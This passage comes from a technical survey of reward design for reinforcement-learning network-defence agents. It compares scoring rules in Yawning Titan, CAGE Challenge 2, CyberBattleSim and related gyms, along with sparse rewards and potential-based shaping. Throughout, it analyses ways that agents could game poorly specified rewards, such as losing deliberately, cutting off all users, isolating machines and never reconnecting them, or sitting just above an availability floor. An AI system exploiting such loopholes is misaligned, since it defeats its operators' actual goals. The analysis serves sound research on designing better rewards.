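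The published reward values may create a further problem, though Acuto and colleagues do not report agents exploiting it. Losing ends the episode, which also stops the penalties at every step. A defender that holds the attacker at 31 nodes out of 100 loses about 31 points a step, so after seven steps it has lost more than the 200-point difference between winning and losing. With the default of zero for both outcomes, there is no such difference. A defender that cannot get back below the threshold would then score higher by losing quickly.

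*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) tested sparse rewards in Yawning Titan. Such rewards avoid many of these interactions, but they cannot score the loss of a service because the gym has none.

### Scoring whether users get through

Yawning Titan and PrimAITE both come from Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, a Dstl-funded program. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), a paper from the program, explains that commercial security products have begun to use machine learning to choose responses to attacks, but ignore the mission and context. This is a particular concern for armed forces, which often cannot send many skilled defenders to the front line.

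Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence's *PrimAITE* lists connections, IP addresses, ports and traffic among the features that the simulator models. With traffic in the simulation, a designer can have simulated users request a web page or query a database, and penalize the defender when a request fails. The weighted sum might then be

r = −(a × failed page requests + b × failed database queries + c × defender's actions)

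where a, b and c are the weights. The first two components measure what users experience, and the third is an action penalty like those in Yawning Titan.

In an invented example, three employees each request a web page at every step, and the page draws its content from one database server. The defender loses 1 point for each failed request and 0.1 points for each defensive action. If restoring the database server takes it offline for five steps, 15 requests fail and the defender loses 15.1 points. If the defender restores a laptop that nobody is using, it loses 0.1 points. Yawning Titan deducts 1 point for either restore.

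The web server in this example keeps running, but its users see an error. A price list that treats every machine alike does not account for this dependence of one machine on another. Nor does it account for outages in which no machine is compromised or isolated, such as when someone closes the wrong port on a firewall or an intruder deletes the database and leaves. A service score counts failures at every step, so a longer outage loses more points without a separate rule about duration.

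The score for working services doesn't change when an intruder quietly copies the database, because no requests fail, so the reward still needs a component for compromise. Nor does it change during an outage if no simulated user needs the service while it is down, so the designer's assumptions about users affect the score as much as the weights do. For example, if a server handles payroll once a month and the episode covers an ordinary afternoon, taking it offline appears harmless.

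Measuring services directly also leaves open how much each is worth. Bates and colleagues include PrimAITE among the popular gyms with dense, hand-designed rewards. *CAGE Challenge 4* ties its rewards to the actions of simulated users, but its designers still have to choose how much each failure counts. Someone has to decide how many failed page views equal one failed database query, and how many of either the organization would accept to remove an intruder.

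## Counting downtime directly: reimaging, isolation and a floor on availability

A simulator can penalize downtime without modeling individual users. It only has to count the machines that are offline or cut off at each step and make the score depend on that count. Researchers built models like this before CAGE Challenge 2 and Yawning Titan appeared.

### Seven steps offline

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019) model a contest over ten servers. Moving target defense means repeatedly changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. In this model, which builds on earlier work by Prakash and Wellman, the defender can change a server only by reimaging it.

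At each step the attacker can probe one server. The first probe has about a 5 percent chance of taking it over, and each failed probe raises the chance for the next, so a takeover needs between five and six probes on average. The defender can reimage one server per step. Reimaging erases the attacker's control and progress on that server but takes it offline for seven steps. The defender sees every probe but cannot tell whether it succeeded.

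The defender's reward for a step is

u = w × f(c) + (1 − w) × f(c + d)

where c is the share of servers that are running under the defender's control and d is the share that are offline. The function f is an S-shaped curve:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(x − 0.2)))

(The paper prints f without the first 1 in the denominator, but its published payoffs fit only this standard form.)

The weight w sets the defender's preference between what Eghtesad and colleagues call availability (w = 1) and confidentiality (w = 0). Under availability, only running servers that the defender controls count. Under confidentiality, an offline server counts as much as a working one because the attacker doesn't control it.

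The reward has no separate penalty for reimaging. Suppose the defender holds all ten servers and reimages one. At w = 1, its reward falls from 0.982 to 0.971 a step for seven steps, a total loss of 0.079. At w = 0.5 the loss is half that, and at w = 0 it is zero. A 14-step reimage would double the loss. Reimaging a server that the attacker already holds does not lower the reward at any weight, because the defender was getting no credit for that server. CAGE Challenge 2, by contrast, deducts one point for a restore whichever side holds the server.

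The curve also makes each further outage reduce the reward by more. Losing one of three running servers reduces it by 0.12 a step, about eleven times as much as losing the first of ten. The curve is steepest when 20 percent of servers are running, so a defender that keeps half of them running still earns 83 percent of the maximum reward. If the curve were steepest at 80 percent, the first reimage would reduce the reward by 0.76 instead of 0.079, about ten times as much.

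Discounting also affects when reimaging is worthwhile. Suppose a compromised server would stay compromised indefinitely, a reimaged one would stay clean, and every step of a working server had the same value. At w = 1, reimaging is then worthwhile when the chance of compromise exceeds 1 − γ⁷. This threshold is about 7 percent at γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, and 52 percent at γ = 0.9. Eghtesad and colleagues warn that with a discount factor like 0.9, the best policy may be never to act.

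### What the weights did to the defenders

Eghtesad and colleagues alternately trained attackers and defenders, each against the opponent's best current mix of policies, until neither side improved. They repeated this for different goals. An attacker seeking control gains only from servers it holds, while one seeking disruption also gains from offline servers. The table gives the final payoffs when the attacker loses 0.05 points for each probe. A payoff is the discounted total reward over 1,000 steps, roughly 100 times the average reward per step. The defender's maximum is 98.20.

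| Attacker's goal | Defender's goal | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Availability | 35.05 | 92.07 |
| Control | Confidentiality | 26.89 | 98.20 |
| Disruption | Availability | 63.03 | 87.37 |
| Disruption | Confidentiality | 79.31 | 97.90 |

The study does not report how often the defenders reimaged servers, but the payoffs give some evidence. In the second row, the attacker's 26.89 is exactly what it would earn by never probing. It kept attacking a defender that was penalized for downtime but gave up against one that wasn't, most likely because the latter would reimage servers so readily that attacking was pointless. Neither payoff in that row includes downtime, so both would be the same even if most of the servers were offline.

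The last row allows a rough estimate of downtime, because this attacker gains from it. On the curve, a payoff of 79.31 implies that about five of the ten servers were either offline or in the attacker's hands. The defender's 97.90 implies that the attacker held only about 0.3 of a server on average. So four or five servers were probably offline at any time, which would require a reimage in six or seven of every ten steps. When the defender valued availability (third row), the same calculation gives three or four servers offline or compromised in total. Penalizing downtime seems to have made the defender more selective but let the attacker hold more servers.

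Even a defender trained to value availability reimaged some servers unnecessarily. Against an attacker that never probed, its payoff was 97.47 out of a maximum of 98.20, a gap that corresponds to roughly one reimage every eleven steps. A simple rule that reimaged a random server every four steps scored 95.83 in the same test. That rule keeps an average of 1.75 of the ten servers offline for no benefit, but loses only 2.4 percent of the maximum payoff. An organization would probably consider that much needless downtime a greater loss.

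The attacker's goal mattered too. When each probe carried a 0.2-point penalty, an attacker seeking control gave up even against a defender that valued availability. An attacker seeking disruption kept probing, and the defender's payoff fell from 98 to about 88. This attacker benefits whether a probe captures the server or prompts the defender to take it offline.

The model leaves out lost data and the time of day, but *Rebuild Compromised Host CM0027*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists data loss and downtime during business hours among the risks of a rebuild.

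### Isolation and the machines behind it

Isolating one machine can also cut off others that connect through it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) includes this effect in the reward. Its emulated network has 100 nodes and 172 links and uses software-defined networking, in which a central program controls how traffic flows. The attacker spreads from a few compromised nodes toward a critical server. At each step the defender can isolate and patch a node, reconnect a node, move the critical server to another location, or do nothing.

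Unless the defender loses the critical server or attempts an invalid action, its reward at step t is

r = 1 − α × (U/N) × βᵗ − C × r_c × βᵗ − m

U is the number of nodes that cannot reach the critical server, N is the total number of nodes, and C is the number newly compromised in that step. The weight r_c is the penalty for each new compromise, and m is the penalty if the defender moves the server. The parameters α and β are at least 1. A β above 1 raises the penalties as time passes, which encourages the agent to contain the attack quickly.

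With α = β = 1, every unreachable node lowers the reward by 0.01 a step. Isolating a laptop at the edge of the network lowers it by 0.01 a step, and isolating a junction with nine machines behind it lowers it by 0.1. The penalty lasts until the connection returns, unlike the 10-point penalty for isolation in Yawning Titan. A compromise counts only in the step when it happens, so an infected node that remains connected adds no further penalty unless the attacker spreads from it.

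Han and colleagues trained many agents to find the best response. When the attacker could see 34 of the 100 nodes, the best policy isolated four nodes and preserved 92. When the attacker could see 51, it isolated five and preserved 82. The network therefore lost 8 and 18 nodes, more than the policy isolated each time, so counting only isolations would have understated the damage.

These results show that an agent can learn to make a few well-chosen isolations when the reward counts everyone affected. They provide less evidence about how soon users would get their connections back, because the published sequences consist only of isolations. The defender also had good information, from a detection system that found 90 percent of compromised nodes. Much of the study concerns attacks that corrupt this information during training. An attacker could cause the agent to learn worse responses by making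 a few healthy nodes look infected or infected ones look healthy.

With α = β = 1, the reward also favors total shutdown over losing the critical server. Disconnecting every node from the server gives 0, as long as no new compromise occurs, while losing the server gives −1. An agent that could find no other way to protect the server would therefore cut off all its users. Raising α above 2 would reverse that preference. An invalid action, such as isolating a node that is already isolated, also gives −1, so for that step a harmless mistake is penalized as heavily as losing the server.

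### A fee for unplugging a machine

In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added three actions to CAGE Challenge 2. *Isolate* disconnects a machine, *unisolate* reconnects it, and *patch* makes attacks on it more likely to fail. They also removed the decoys that several leading competition entries had relied on, arguing that an organization should set these up in advance.

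Isolating a machine subtracts 0.2 points for a user workstation, 0.4 for an enterprise machine and 0.5 for an operational one. Tholl and colleagues say this penalty simulates the disruption to the network, but they don't specify whether the gym subtracts it once or at every step. If it applies once, a defender can isolate the operational server in the first step and make every attempt to disrupt that server fail for the rest of the episode. The factory would go without its server, but the defender would lose only 0.5 points. If the penalty applies at every step, the same policy loses 50 points in 100 steps, more than three times what the winning competition entry lost in total against B-line.

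Dstl's *yawning_titan.envs.specific.nsa_node_def*, one of Yawning Titan's specialized environments, documents an optional per-step penalty for the number of isolated nodes. The penalty is off by default.

In the CAGE Challenge 2 extension, isolating a machine doesn't remove the attacker's access to it. Once the defender reconnects the machine, the attacker can use it again unless the defender has removed the attacker or restored the machine. Under a one-time penalty, a defender that has isolated an infected workstation has little reason to restore and reconnect it, because it loses another point for restoring and gains nothing for reconnecting. A penalty at every step would make the cleanup worthwhile after about five steps, if the machine then stayed clean.

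The paper lists no penalty for patching or reconnecting. Each patch raises a machine's chance of resisting an attack by 30 percentage points, up to 100 percent, and each attack lowers it by 35 points. Four patches in a row therefore guarantee that the next attack fails. If there is no penalty, an agent can patch machines whenever no other action would earn more reward. Real patches often require a restart, so an operator might not want machines patched that often.

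Tholl and colleagues also rescaled the reward so that a step could earn between −2.5 and 2.5 points instead of only losing them:

new reward = 5 × (old reward + 13.1) / 13.1 − 2.5

The figure of 13.1 is the largest single-step loss in 100,000 steps of a random policy. The researchers expected a mix of positive and negative values to give the learner a clearer signal. The change may help with training, but it doesn't alter the relative penalties or the best policy. The penalty for isolating a workstation is still one-fifth of the penalty for restoring it.

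Averaged over ten runs, agents trained with PPO performed about as well in the extended gym as in the original, so the additional actions evidently did not prevent learning. The study reports total rewards, but not how often the agents isolated machines or how many were still unplugged at the end, so it is unknown whether the agents overused isolation. An agent that never used the new action could have produced a similar learning curve.

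### A limit instead of a price

Microsoft released the CyberBattleSim simulator in April 2021, mainly to train attackers, and supplied a scripted defender that scans machines and reimages those it finds infected. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes reimaging as an operation that takes several steps. In a derived version, documented in C-CyberBattleSim's *Static Defenders*, the machine is offline throughout reimaging. An attacker that has made its access persistent regains control when the machine comes back, so the downtime achieves nothing.

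Neither of these descriptions includes a penalty for reimaging. Instead, the defender has to keep availability from falling below a set minimum, which the simulator calls an SLA, after the service-level agreements in which companies promise customers a minimum uptime. The project's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *CyberBattleSim*, include an example with ten machines and a floor of 80 percent. The attacker can win by taking over every machine or by pushing availability below the floor. If all machines count equally, the defender can have two offline at once but loses if a third goes down. An attacker could therefore win by getting detected on three machines in quick succession, if the defender responds by reimaging all three.

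*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) takes Microsoft's simulator, which had no defender that could learn, and adds one that can reimage machines, block or allow traffic, and stop or start services. At each step, the defender's reward is the attacker's reward with the sign reversed. If availability falls below 60 percent, the defender loses 5,000 points and the episode ends. With no defense, a trained attacker earns about 320 points in a full episode of 2,000 steps, so the penalty is more than 15 times what the defender is likely to lose to an attacker. The 60 percent floor therefore works as a hard limit, and the defenders needed at least 300,000 training steps to stay above it consistently.

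An untrained defender that acted at random broke the limit after about 140 steps. The trained attacker had earned 72.6 points by then, compared with 137.8 points against a trained defender that kept the network running. The attacker earned over seven times as much per step against the random defender, but its total was lower because that defender shut down the network so early that the attacker ran out of time. The attacker's score alone therefore favors the random defender, so any comparison of defenders in this setup has to include episode length or the 5,000-point penalty.

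Ending the episode at the limit also distorted training when the attacker and defender learned together. The defender kept breaking the limit early in training, and the attacker had to start again each time, so it never learned to get far into the network. In the final evaluation, the attacker earned only 6 points in 2,000 steps, both against the defender and with no defender present. An attacker acting at random earned far more with no defender, so the low score against the defender was not evidence of a good defense. Kunz and colleagues then kept the 5,000-point penalty but let the episode continue. The new attacker earned 309.7 points against no defense and 96.4 against the defender trained with it, which is a more believable measure of that defender's skill.

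With a floor of 60 percent and ten equally weighted machines, the defender can keep four offline indefinitely and lose nothing. Kunz and colleagues do not report how close their trained defenders stayed to the floor. The simulator does not model network traffic, so its availability figure cannot show whether anyone was trying to use the offline machines.

### One outage under each design

Suppose a defender keeps four of ten machines offline or isolated for 100 steps, and the attacker does nothing. The table applies each scoring rule to this case. The row for the CAGE Challenge 2 extension assumes all four are workstations.

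| Design | What the defender loses | What the simulator must track | How an agent can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost uptime (Eghtesad and colleagues, w = 1) | About 10 percent of the maximum reward | Which servers are offline, and for how long | Take servers down while most are still running and the curve is nearly flat |
| Lost connections (Han and colleagues, α = β = 1) | 40 percent of the maximum reward | Every link and the routes to the critical server | Cut off all users to save the server |
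| Isolation fee (Tholl and colleagues) | 0.8 points if charged once, 80 if charged at every step | Which machines are isolated | If charged once, isolate early and never reconnect |
| Availability floor (Kunz and colleagues) | Nothing, but a fifth machine would lose 5,000 points | The share of the network available | Stay just above the floor |

Only designs that penalize downtime at every step discourage long outages. A one-time penalty discourages frequent isolation, and a floor discourages taking too much of the network down at once. A designer could combine a floor with a per-step penalty, but would then have to choose a value for each. The floor would rule out a collapse, and the penalty would give the defender a reason to reconnect machines well before that point.

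Counting machines also doesn't show which of them matter most. Han and colleagues give one server special status and treat the other nodes alike, while Eghtesad and colleagues treat all ten servers as interchangeable. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) proposes a score that accounts for how critical each resource is and whether the defender prioritizes confidentiality, integrity or availability. Such a score could distinguish losing a payroll server from losing a spare laptop, but an outage would still count the same whether or not anyone was using the machine. *CAGE Challenge 4* addresses this by scoring simulated users' lost work.

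## Sparse against dense rewards: the Alan Turing Institute experiments

The designs above come from different gyms with different attackers, so comparing their results cannot show which kind of reward trains the better defender. A team at the Alan Turing Institute tested this more directly by changing the reward while keeping the gym the same. In 2023 it adjusted the penalties in CAGE Challenge 2. In 2025 and 2026 it replaced dense rewards with sparse ones.

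### Adjusting the penalties

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, began with the agent that won CAGE Challenge 2. They retrained it on a later version of the gym with two bugs fixed. It lost 16.0 points in 100 steps against the B-line attacker, compared with 13.8 in the competition. They then trained it 15 times with each altered reward and scored every version with the original reward to make the results comparable.

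Dividing all the penalties by ten doesn't change their relative sizes, so the best policy stays the same. Against B-line, agents trained with the smaller penalties eventually matched the baseline but learned much more slowly. Against Meander, they lost 43.7 points in 100 steps, while the baseline lost 17.0. Multiplying all the penalties by ten did no lasting harm against either attacker and sped up early training against B-line.

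Another version multiplied the 1-point and 10-point penalties by ten but kept the 0.1-point penalty for a compromised workstation. If the restore penalty rose with the others of its size, one restore then counted as much as 100 steps of a compromised workstation, up from ten. These agents lost 42.2 points against Meander, which spends much of its time among the workstations. Dividing every penalty by ten did just as much damage without changing the ratio between penalties, so the new ratio may not explain the loss.

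The team also tried adding 0.1 points or 1 point to every step that would otherwise have scored zero. With the larger bonus, restoring a lone compromised workstation breaks even after about two steps instead of ten, because leaving it infected now also loses the bonus. The scores hardly changed, though. Against B-line, the defending agents lost 15.5 points with the small bonus and 15.8 with the large one, and neither improvement was statistically significant. The defending agent relies mostly on analysis and removal, which may be why the relative penalty for a restore mattered so little.

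A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations that its own model predicts poorly. Adding one raised losses slightly, to 18.1 points against B-line and 19.0 against Meander, and made them vary more from episode to episode. Curiosity had helped earlier CAGE agents against B-line. Bates and colleagues suggest that the winning agent had little left to discover because of the bug fixes and its built-in rule for choosing decoys.

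The team later described the 2023 results as inconclusive, but the results do show that two rewards with the same best policy can produce very different agents. This matters for interpreting the later experiments.

### Five rewards and a common score

The 2025 study *Less is more?* compared three rewards in Yawning Titan. The full version, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, includes those results and adds two rewards, another order of play, a second learning algorithm and tests in MiniCAGE. The five rewards are as follows.

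| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised node | Not tested |
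| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised node, −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE Challenge 2 reward |

A good defender may collect the sparse positive reward at almost every step. The reward still implies a judgment about harm, because it is the same whether one node is compromised or fifty. Once one node is compromised, losing a second reduces the agent's reward only if the network then takes longer to clean.

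To compare agents trained on different rewards, the team needed a separate measure. The usual practice of checking the network at the end of each step misses some intrusions. If the attacker captures a third node and the defender then restores it, the step ends with two compromised nodes, just as if the attack had never happened. The ground truth score counts both moments:

score for a step = max(nodes compromised during the step, nodes compromised at its end)

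In this example the score is 3. Lower is better, and the score does not depend on the reward used in training.

In Yawning Titan, the team arranged 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes in a line, with a fixed entry point for the attacker. It attacked in 90 percent of steps, and every attack succeeded. The defender could scan or restore, and in an extended version could also place decoys. The team used three turn orders, in which the attacker always moved first, the defender always moved first, or the first mover alternated from step to step after a random start. The alternating order, which the study calls random, sometimes gives the attacker two moves in a row.

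For every combination, the researchers trained 25 agents from scratch and evaluated each over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They used PPO throughout and repeated the extended version with DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action. The whole project took about 1,478 processor days.

### The results in Yawning Titan

The table shows the average number of compromised nodes per step for agents trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan figures are for the version with decoys, averaged over all network sizes and orders of play. The "worst 5%" columns show the average over the worst 5 percent of outcomes.

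| Reward | Yawning Titan | Worst 5% | MiniCAGE | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |

The advantage of the two rewards that include a point for a clean network is large in Yawning Titan, and it holds with DQN, where they averaged 1.12 and 1.48 compromised nodes against 3.80 and 5.44 for the dense rewards. (One published PPO figure for the complex dense reward must be an error, since it is an average of 8.73 compromised nodes in a network of five. The overall average of 6.21 fits a value of about 1.65 there, so the comparison probably stands.)

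When the attacker moves first, no defender can score below 0.90, because a node is compromised in 90 percent of steps whatever the defender does. In the 50-node network, all 25 agents trained with each of the two leading rewards achieved this score by restoring a node at every step. No agent trained with dense rewards achieved it, and these agents averaged 10 to 13 compromised nodes. When the defender moved first and could place decoys, most of the agents trained with the two leading rewards kept all 50 nodes clean for the whole episode.

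The random order was much harder. In the 50-node network, the sparse positive agents averaged 27 compromised nodes and the sparse positive-negative agents 18, while both groups of dense agents averaged more than 31. The best agent trained with either leading reward averaged 0.94, so training sometimes produced an excellent defense but often failed badly. The 50-node network with random order accounts for about two-thirds of the sparse positive reward's overall average. Without it, the averages would be roughly 0.9 and 1.0 for the two leading rewards and 4.4 for the dense ones.

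The sparse negative reward did badly because it penalizes the defender only when every node is lost, so a defender that holds one node out of fifty receives no penalty. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on this reward earned an average return of 0.0, the maximum, while an average of 9.3 nodes were compromised. Bates and colleagues instead emphasize that the penalty becomes rarer as the defender improves, leaving it less to learn from. But these agents had already maximized their reward, so more training would not have given them a reason to protect more nodes.

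The 2025 study also identified a weakness in the sparse positive reward, which works well only if the agent can reach the rewarded outcome often. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, a successful attack always leaves a compromised node at the end of the step. The agent can then earn its point only in the 10 percent of steps when the attacker is idle. In this setting, the dense negative reward did better in networks of 10 or more nodes. In the largest network, it averaged 8.3 compromised nodes, compared with 12.7 for the sparse reward.

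### Why did the dense rewards do worse?

The dense negative reward in Yawning Titan has no action costs. When the attacker moves first, it favors the same policy as the sparse positive reward, which is to restore each node as soon as it is compromised so that every step ends with a clean network. Agents trained on the dense reward did worse because they failed to find that policy. Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards bias agents by setting arbitrary exchange rates between different events, but that cannot explain these results. The experiment is good evidence that the sparse reward is easier to learn from in this gym, but not that the dense reward reflects a worse judgment about security.

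The team tested whether the learning problem arose because positive rewards work better than penalties. It subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean network scored 0 and any other scored −1. In a 10-node network with decoys, the shifted reward matched the original in both fixed orders of play and did slightly worse in the random order (1.22 compromised nodes against 0.99). The team also turned the dense negative reward into a positive one, worth a point for each clean node. This still did far worse than the sparse rewards, so the sign was evidently not the main cause.

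A wider set of constant shifts did affect training at first, although such shifts leave the best policy unchanged. PPO trains the policy together with an estimate of future reward, and the problem arose because the standard implementation limits the size of their combined update. When the constant made the estimates badly wrong, correcting them used up most of the limit and left little for improving the policy. Most of the differences disappeared after the researchers gave each part its own network and its own limit and did some further tuning.

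This finding suggests another explanation that the ablations do not rule out. The dense reward's larger numbers could slow PPO as the constants did. In a 50-node network, the dense negative reward runs from 0 to −50 per step, while the sparse positive reward runs from 0 to 1. Large rewards can also hurt DQN's training, and its developers limited reward sizes in Atari games partly for this reason. The ablations changed the dense reward's sign but did not divide it by the number of nodes, which would be a simple test of this explanation. The team's 2023 results show how much the size of a reward can matter even when the relative values it assigns to outcomes stay the same.

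Reward size also complicates the claim that sparse rewards make training more stable. The study measures stability by how much the average return fluctuates during training, and its published formula does not adjust for the size of the reward. A return that can fall to −5,000 will naturally fluctuate by more points than one that stays between 0 and 100. The sparse positive and dense negative rewards tied at 0.12 on the study's normalized measure of variation between training runs.

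### A smaller advantage in MiniCAGE

MiniCAGE is a better test of whether the relative weights in a reward are themselves harmful, because the standard CAGE reward penalizes restores and weights machines differently. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward averaged 1.29 compromised machines, about 9 percent fewer than the 1.41 for agents trained with the standard reward. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51. In the worst 5 percent of outcomes, the standard agents did better, with 2.02 compromised machines against 3.11 for the sparse positive agents. The pattern was the same with DQN.

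The sparse positive agents confined the attacker to less important machines. The attacker gained full control of an enterprise server about 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 times against the standard agents. But it disrupted the operational server more often than it did against the standard agents (0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03). The ground truth score counts every machine equally, so it cannot be used to weigh one result against the other. Most operators would probably want to know how bad a disruption is before choosing between the defenses.

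The score also ignores the disruption that defending causes. Restoring a machine improves the score whenever it removes an intruder and never worsens it, however many users lose access. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moves first, an agent achieves a perfect score by wiping a machine at every step. The score is a useful measure of how well a defender keeps intruders out, but it cannot show that a sparse reward balances security and disruption better.

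Scored with the official CAGE reward, which does penalize restores, the sparse positive agents lost an average of 1.37 points per step, compared with 0.99 for the standard agents and 1.01 for the sparse positive-negative agents. Bates and colleagues note that the median loss was lower with both sparse rewards (0.97 and 0.96 points, against 1.09), and say that a few disruptions of the operational server, at 10 points each, raised the mean loss. They think more tuning might solve this.

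The published counts do not fit that explanation well. The sparse positive agents lost 137 points per episode, but their 0.28 disruptions, at 10 points each, would account for only about 3 of those points. The sparse positive-negative agents allowed more disruptions, 2.56, but lost fewer points, 101. Either the penalty continued for many steps after some disruptions, or the counts and the scores come from different sets of runs.

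A more serious problem is that the standard agents, which lost about 99 points per episode, had not found a good policy even for their own reward. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary PPO against B-line in CAGE Challenge 2 for 300,000 steps, about an eighth as long, and it lost 21.5 points. Bates and colleagues used their algorithms' default settings without tuning them. Their MiniCAGE experiment therefore compares sparse rewards with poorly trained dense-reward agents, and a well-tuned dense-reward agent might reverse the result.

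The researchers recommend sparse, goal-aligned rewards as the default but do not claim they are always better. They acknowledge that they tested only a few dense rewards, that their score requires information no real defender has, and that sparse rewards work partly because each episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network. A large organization may always have an infected machine somewhere, so an agent there would rarely earn the point for a completely clean network.

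Hicks and colleagues repeat the recommendation in their guidelines for gym designers. This is not independent support, since they cite these experiments and the two groups share authors. For large networks, they also suggest starting training on a small network, where the agent receives the reward more often, and then increasing the size.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy alone

A designer who wants frequent feedback without new exchange rates has another option. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the rule mentioned earlier for Yawning Titan's vulnerability bonus, that an extra reward is safe if it equals the change in a fixed measure of the network's state. That measure is called the potential, written Φ (phi), and the designer is free to choose it. In network defense it might be higher when fewer machines are compromised. Each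 time the environment moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping.

Suppose the potential is −2 for each compromised machine and γ is 0.99. When a machine is compromised, the agent receives 0.99 × (−2) − 0 = −1.98. If the machine stays compromised for another step, the agent receives 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02. When the agent then restores it, it receives 0 + 2 = 2. Discounted to the start, these rewards are −1.98, 0.0198 and 1.9602, which add up to exactly zero. The agent is penalized as soon as it loses the machine and rewarded as soon as it recovers it, but it gains nothing overall from losing and recovering it.

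The cancellation works for any sequence of states. The potential of each state appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Discounting gives both the same weight, so only the first and last states remain:

F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + … = γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

where T is the number of steps. If the last potential is zero, every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(first state), and their ranking stays the same.

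Yawning Titan's vulnerability bonus has no such protection, because it rewards an improvement without penalizing the reverse. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus of this kind in small grid mazes, rewarding agents for moving closer to the goal but not penalizing them for moving away. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two squares could earn about as much reward as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with the bonus learned the task.

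CAGE episodes stop at a fixed step, whatever state the network is in, and at γ = 0.99 the final state's potential keeps much of its weight after discounting. If training treats that step as a true ending, the designer has to set the final potential to zero. Otherwise the shaping adds a small reward for finishing with a clean network, which could change the best policy.

Bates and colleagues say it is an open question whether anyone can construct a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the cancellation holds for every possible sequence of states, and therefore also for agents with a limited view. During training, the simulator can calculate the potential from the true state of the network. It is harder to establish whether the shaping helps such an agent learn.

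Whether potential-based shaping speeds up learning depends on the potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some algorithms, shaping has the same effect as giving the learner starting estimates of how good each situation is. Shaping therefore saves time when those estimates are good, but the learner has to unlearn bad ones. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that even adding a constant to the potential can affect the speed of learning.

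In the maze experiments, a potential based on the shortest open path to the goal sped up learning on a map with lava. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in early training. A potential that only counts compromised machines may have a similar weakness, because it ignores the routes to the critical server.

The guarantee also preserves any fault in the original reward. After a potential is added to the standard CAGE reward, a restore still carries the same penalty as ten steps of a compromised workstation. Shaping can help an agent find the best policy under those weights, but it does not correct poorly chosen weights.

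### Shaping in network defense

Martinez and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They gave PPO agents a potential based on how badly each machine appeared to be compromised and how critical it was, and tested it at three strengths. They compared this with ordinary PPO and with their own method, in which a language model occasionally generates advice on how to respond to a newly compromised machine. An agent whose action matches the advice receives a bonus of up to 0.01 points. The table gives the average score per 100-step episode after 300,000 training steps. For the potential, it shows the best of the three strengths.

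| Gym and attacker | Ordinary PPO | Potential-based shaping | Language-model bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

Potential-based shaping finished behind ordinary PPO in three of the four cases. The theorem concerns the best possible policy, not the one an agent has reached after 3,000 episodes, so this result does not contradict it. A different potential or longer training might give another result. Martinez and colleagues do not claim that their own bonus preserves the best policy, but it is unlikely to change which policy is best because it can add at most 1 point to a 100-step episode, the same as the penalty for one restore.

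Dasgupta (2026), in *Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, reports better results from shaped rewards that periodically add information about each node's importance and the state of the attack, with defenders learning significantly faster across several simulated enterprise networks. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the original guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed over time, so it may not apply if the shaping rule changes during training.

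Sometimes a designer wants to change the best policy. Mujtaba and colleagues modified CAGE Challenge 2 so that three important servers did not count toward the standard reward, then added a bonus for actions that protected them. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because the standard reward gave the agent no incentive to defend those servers. With the bonus, about 91 percent of the agents' actions in a network of 16 machines served the chosen goal. In the largest networks, with up to 61 machines, that share fell toward zero. The researchers suspect that the bonus became too rare, relative to the growing number of states and actions, for the agents to learn from it.

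## Agents that restore machines at almost every step

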